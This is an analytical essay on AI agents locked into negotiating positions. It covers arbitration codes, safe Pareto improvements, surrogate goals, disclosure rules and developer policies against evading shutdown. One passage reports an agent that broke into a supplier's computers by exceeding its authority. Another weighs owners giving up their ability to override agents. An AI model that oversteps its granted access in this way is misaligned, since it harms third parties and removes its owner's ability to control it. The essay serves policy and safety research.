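Australia's 2021 News Media Bargaining Code is a stronger remedy for one industry. It lets the government designate digital platforms, which must then bargain in good faith with news publishers. If talks fail, each side submits a final offer and arbitrators choose one of the two, which makes an extreme offer risky. Suppose the buyer of the machine has locked her offer at 220 and an arbitrator thinks 250 is fair. The seller can submit 279 and win, because his offer is slightly closer to 250. A buyer who expects arbitration therefore has a reason to start near 250.

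The code binds both sides and leaves a hardliner little to gain from waiting. The government did not designate any platform in the code's first years, but the threat of designation helped persuade Google and Meta to pay many publishers. The procedure would be too expensive to use for a machine worth 300. It suits large, repeated deals between parties that cannot easily replace each other, and a lock would also be most valuable in those deals.

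### What falls between the rules

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, prepared for the Australian government, that distinguishes three settings for AI agents. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment that nobody governs. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise from interactions between agents and are beyond any single organisation's controls.

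A simple example is two locked agents that reach an impasse. Neither has malfunctioned, there is no contract for a court to interpret, and neither owner has broken a promise to the other. Both owners have lost a share of the surplus, but neither has an obvious legal claim. If both trade on a platform, its operator could forbid such locks, but two firms that deal with each other directly have no such operator.

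No general rule requires an owner to disclose whether she can still change her agent's position. A seller negotiating with the agent may therefore have to guess whether to wait for the owner to change it, and a regulator could not count the agents whose positions are fixed. Financial regulators are unusual in requiring firms to have kill switches for ordinary commercial software.

The law is equally undeveloped for a host that sells locked agents as a service. Customers might want protection against having their agents suspended mid-negotiation, while the public might want someone to be able to suspend them. EU rules on online platforms give business users some safeguards, but the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* notes that the omnibus would repeal the main regulation that provides them. A draft opinion from one of the Parliament's committees (European Parliament,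 2026) argues for keeping protection against unfair suspension. Neither text covers a customer who has paid the host to ignore her later instructions.

People outside a negotiation usually have the least protection. If a hospital and a drug maker use locked agents that fail to agree, contract law gives patients no say in how either agent was set up. A health service could require a human override in its own hospitals' contracts, but it would have much less control over a foreign drug maker, whose agent could then hold out for a higher price.

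## Norms and agent designs that reduce the reward for stubbornness

Even where no regulator or platform restrains their agents, two firms can design them so that clashing demands do less harm, or so that a firm gains less by locking its agent into a demand.

### A fallback for clashing demands

Suppose the buyer of the machine has locked her agent at 220 and the seller has locked his at 280. Normally the sale fails and both gain nothing. But suppose both agents contain the same renegotiation clause, which takes effect only if the demands clash and the other agent has the clause too. The buyer then pays 280, the seller receives 220, and the remaining 60 goes to a charity that neither would otherwise support. Each gains 20. Against an agent without the clause, each agent keeps to its original demand.

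The fallback wastes 60, but an impasse would have wasted 100. It also favours neither side, since the buyer pays what she would have paid by giving in, and the seller receives what he would have received by giving in.

The clause is an example of a safe Pareto improvement. It is "safe" because every party does at least as well with the clause as without it, whatever they would otherwise have done, so nobody has to predict how the talks would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert or hold back. If both demand it, their armies fight and each country loses 3. If only one demands it, that country gains 2 and the other gains nothing. If both hold back, each gains 1.

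The countries can do better by telling their delegates to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it still meant a loss of 3. The delegates then face the same choice as before, so they should demand the desert equally often. But a clash now ends peacefully and is really worth 1 to each country. Each country gives this instruction only if the other does too.

In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert one time in four, so war breaks out one time in 16, and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise the average to 1. The countries don't need to know these figures. They only need to expect that their delegates will play two games with the same structure in the same way, and will never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does.

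### Why a fallback can raise demands

The delegates still treat a clash as a disaster, but a buyer who chooses her own limit knows about the fallback. If the fallback is worth 20 to her, she risks nothing by locking her agent. Against a locked seller she gets 20 whether or not she locks, and against a flexible seller locking gets her 80 instead of 50. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks.

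The table applies this to the market in which firms choose between flexible agents and agents committed to demanding 80 out of 100.

| Each side's gain when demands clash | Average gain if owners keep their old choices | Stable share of committed agents after owners adapt | Average gain after owners adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 60% | 32 |
| 10 | 36 | 75% | 28 |
| 20 | 39 | 100% | 20 |
| 40 | 46 | 100% | 40 |

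A small fallback helps firms if their demands stay the same, but harms them if it leads more of them to lock their agents. A fallback of 40 is large enough to help even when every agent is locked. But firms that could agree in advance on a nearly even split would hardly need a fallback clause.

The countries' solution can work here too. The buyer can let her agent decide whether to insist on 220, and instruct it to treat a clash as worth nothing, although she will get 20 from one. This only works if the seller can check that instruction.

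*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two standards a seller might apply. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the counterpart would not take part. Suppose the buyer locks her agent at 220 against everyone, but only because she expects most sellers to have the clause. She meets the first standard but fails the second. If she then meets a locked seller without the clause, the sale fails because she was counting on a fallback he doesn't offer. Researchers disagree about whether the second standard is necessary.

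A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to erase a firm's customer records. The firm could design its agent to care slightly more about a worthless file than about the records, without making it more willing to pay. The blackmailer then has more reason to threaten the file than the records. If the agent refuses to pay and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the firm loses only the file.

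### Selling the impasse to an outsider

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for fallbacks that avoid moral hazard by leaving the parties' incentives unchanged. An outside investor can produce such a fallback in the machine game, but the paper's theorems imply that side payments and destroying money cannot, because every outcome except an impasse already shares out the full 100.

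Before choosing their agents, the buyer and seller sell an investor a certificate. They agree that if their demands clash, they will trade anyway and give the certificate's holder the whole surplus of 100. If each commits 60% of the time, their demands clash 36% of the time, so the certificate is worth 36 on average. If the investor pays 36, the buyer and seller each receive 18, which raises their average gain from 32 to 50, the same as if neither had ever committed. A clash still leaves both with nothing from their own trade, so neither has a new reason to demand more.

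For this to work, the two sides must make no other commitments before the sale of the certificate, and the investor must have no influence on the talks. The price must also stay secret until the talks end, because it would reveal what the investor expects. An investor might still fear that the two sides will take the money and then quietly agree not to clash. That fear would lower the price, but probably not to zero, because the certificate can never cost its holder anything more.

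Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their other methods on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing side payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing between them harder, because a payment that favours one side comes out of the other's gain. The experiment did not involve real negotiations.

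### Agreeing on a fallback

Renegotiation clauses can be incompatible, just as demands can. If the buyer's clause sets a fallback price of 230 and the seller's sets 270, the sale still fails. In a territorial dispute, one country might propose a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war, while the other insists on a coin toss.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. Each program names a set of fallbacks it would accept, and a shared rule picks one that every program has named. The paper uses the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting.

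| Time slot | Value to the first principal | Value to the second principal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |
| No meeting | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, the principals don't meet. Either assistant can add the third slot to its set without rewarding the other's stubbornness, because that slot gives the other principal only 1, the same as giving in would. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well by accepting fallbacks of this kind. If both accept them, each gets at least as much as it would from its least favourite efficient deal. A deal is efficient if no change can make one side better off without harming the other.

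The value of this guarantee depends on how bad a failed negotiation is. In the machine sale, the buyer gains nothing from her least favourite efficient deal, a price of 300, or from an impasse. The guarantee therefore adds nothing to an ordinary sale where any price is possible. It would matter far more between two nuclear powers that would each rather accept any demand than be destroyed, because it would rule out mutual destruction.

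The proof assumes that the two sides commit independently, that they can read each other's programs perfectly, and that neither expects the other to punish it for offering a fallback. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published version offers the fallback even to counterparts that bargain harder because of it. He suggests withholding it from them but has not yet confirmed that the mathematics still works. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that the parties can verify afterwards, which is closer to what an audit of an agent's logs could provide.

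### How early commitments could rule out a fallback

A crude lock can make a fallback impossible. Suppose the buyer sets up a program that destroys her deposit of 100 if she pays more than 220 by any route. If the demands clash and the renegotiation clause has her pay 280, she gains 20 from the deal but loses the 100. She should therefore refuse the fallback, although it would have helped both sides. She could have avoided this by adding an exception for payments that leave the seller with no more than 220. The exception would not weaken her position, because the seller would gain nothing by holding out for it.

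The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the general problem lock-out and distinguishes two forms. In one, an early decision makes a safe improvement impossible to carry out, as the deposit does. The Center's example is a developer's rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could allow an exception for that one change when the system cannot consult a person.

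In the other form, the improvement remains possible but someone no longer has a reason to accept it. An owner who expects a surrogate goal to absorb any threats has little reason to keep her demands modest. If she sets her demands first and adds the surrogate goal later, her counterparts may suspect that she inflated those demands. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitment.

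The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It will also test whether giving models explanatory material improves their advice. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a working method for these tests. According to the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has published a brief report on its first tests, but a staff shortage is slowing progress.

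The Center accepts that AI systems powerful enough to start a catastrophic conflict would probably work out these solutions for themselves. It worries that they, or the people supervising them, might make an irreversible commitment first.

### Refusing to reward a commitment

A buyer can try to keep the seller from gaining anything by his lock, rather than soften a clash. The most direct method is to refuse to deal with locked agents. Against a seller locked at 280, this costs her the 20 she would have gained by giving in. As with a fair floor, the policy pays only if more than 40% of such sellers would unlock their agents and accept 250 rather than lose the sale. Unlike the floor, it lets her pay 280 to a seller whose agent could lower the price but holds firm, perhaps because he has another offer. She therefore has to be able to tell a locked agent from a tough one.

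An agent's refusal to give in may come too late to deter a threat, because the other side might already have committed to it, expecting a different policy. DiGiovanni made this point in a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda. A reader had raised the idea that sufficiently rational agents would never face this problem, because nobody would bother to threaten an agent known never to give in.

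A buyer could also ignore any constraint the seller announces after talks begin. Suppose he says on Thursday that his agent can no longer go below 280, and she insists on 250. Accepting 280 would gain her 20, while insisting gains her 50 if the constraint isn't real and nothing if it is. Insisting is therefore the better choice if she thinks the constraint is less than 60% likely to be real. If both sides ignore constraints announced during the talks, they have less reason to commit then but more reason to do so just beforehand.

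A neutral party could also remove the advantage of locking first. Each owner hands over her agent's program, and the neutral party keeps both programs sealed until noon, then runs them against each other. Neither owner can win by locking first, because the other will not find out in time to adapt. Each owner would still have to ignore any lock the other announced by telephone. With sealed programs, 36% of meetings fail and each side averages 32, whereas in the earlier race to commit, 50% fail and each side averages 25. The neutral party could also check whether both programs contain the same renegotiation clause.

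Each of these policies can itself become a stubborn commitment. A buyer who ignores a late constraint because she doubts it is using her judgement, but if she believes it and still refuses 280, she is turning down a gain of 20 to influence how sellers behave. The same is true if she insists on a neutral party when the seller will only negotiate without one. Two owners with incompatible rules about procedure can reach an impasse even without disagreeing about the price.

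### Rules that developers set for their models

Developers already publish rules that make their models easier to stop. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibited them from pursuing aims such as evading shutdown. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives high priority to not undermining human oversight. It also says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but should not represent that side's interests.

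These rules apply to the model, not to the software around it. Even if the model follows all of them, that software can still enforce a price limit that nobody can change. A rule against lying may even make real locks more valuable, as a law against falsely claiming to have a lock might.

A developer could add rules about bargaining. DiGiovanni mentions writing strong norms of impartiality into a model's published rules, in a form outsiders can audit. For example, a model might apply the same standard of a reasonable price whether it represents the buyer or the seller. Two copies of the model would then be unlikely to clash. But a customer who wants 80 out of 100 may not want an agent that considers 50 reasonable.

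Usage terms reach further because they bind the customer. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas like employment, credit and insurance without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required human review in some similar areas, but only when the results reached consumers, not in dealings between businesses. Neither company's terms would have stopped a manufacturer from locking an agent that buys machines.

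A developer could require customers to keep a way to concede, as well as a way to stop the agent. The developer can see a customer's prompts but not a deposit held elsewhere, so it would depend on counterparts to report breaches.

### Disclosing who can change an agent's position

Agents could also state the limits of their authority when talks begin. A useful disclosure would tell the seller whether anyone can raise the agent's limit, who that is, and how soon they could do it, without revealing the buyer's highest price. The seller could then judge whether to wait.

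Disclosure would help most where flexible agents pretend to be locked. In the war of attrition described earlier, this pretence destroyed more than 60% of the surplus. Verified disclosure would end the contest at once, because each side would know whether the other could give in.

The same disclosure would help an owner who really has locked her agent, by giving her proof of the lock she would otherwise have to arrange herself. Voluntary disclosure would make this worse, because owners of locked agents would be eager to disclose, while owners of flexible agents would prefer to keep the other side guessing. A disclosure rule therefore needs to be combined with a measure that makes locks less profitable, such as a platform fee on committed agents.

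Disclosure also requires a common format, which no single firm can impose on its counterparts. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the things still missing. Without such standards, a seller can't be sure that a disclosure belongs to the agent he is dealing with.

Rival developers have cooperated on safety before. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. They could use the same arrangement to test whether their models help users set up irrevocable commitments, and whether the models suggest a fallback first.

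### When agents exceed their authority

Owners have less reason to give up the power to override an agent if they think it might act outside its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Reid and colleagues cite, finds that failures by AI agents are especially risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

An owner gains at most 30 in the machine game by locking her agent so that she can't stop it. If a locked agent might cost her 3,000 by exceeding its authority, the lock is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below 1%. If she raises her estimate of that chance from 0.5% to 2% after reading that another firm's agent broke into a supplier's computers, she should keep her override.

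Such incidents are a stronger argument against some locks than others. An agent with access to email, bank accounts and other firms' systems can do great damage if nobody can stop it, whereas a few lines of code that reject any price above 220 cannot. An owner alarmed by an incident might keep the power to shut down her agent but leave its price limit locked. That would reduce the risk of an accident, and the seller would have just as much reason to give in. Incidents might therefore lead firms to use simpler locks rather than make fewer commitments.

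### Losing customers to less cautious developers

A developer that restricts locked agents may lose customers to one that allows them. This risk is greatest early on, when few agents are committed. By the earlier figures, a developer that forbids commitment reduces its customers' earnings by 25 per deal if 10% of their counterparts have committed agents, and by nothing if 60% do.

A renegotiation clause avoids much of this problem because it takes effect only when both agents have it. A developer could therefore offer the clause without waiting for its competitors to do the same, as long as customers did not respond by raising their demands.

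Developers would need common rules for restrictions that do put their customers at a disadvantage. Debates about slowing AI development have raised a similar difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that staff from rival AI companies had jointly asked the US government to support tools for pacing development internationally, but had not yet asked any company to slow down. The think tank IFP's proposals on the automation of AI research include the principle that more cautious companies and countries should not be put at a systematic disadvantage. Developers could similarly prepare a common restriction on locked agents and apply it only once their main competitors had agreed.

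Competition can sustain a harmful practice even when everyone involved expects to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. When the market exceeds a critical size, the firms race even though they expect that success would leave them worse off. Commitment devices and regulation of resources improve welfare in only some versions of the model. A race to build AGI differs greatly from a market for purchasing agents, but the result is a reason not to rely on developers' self-interest.

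Customers could also avoid any restriction by locking an open-weight model themselves, though such a lock would be harder to prove than one a large host vouched for. Restraint by the main hosts would therefore make credible locks harder to obtain, but one large host selling a locked mode could undo much of that effect.
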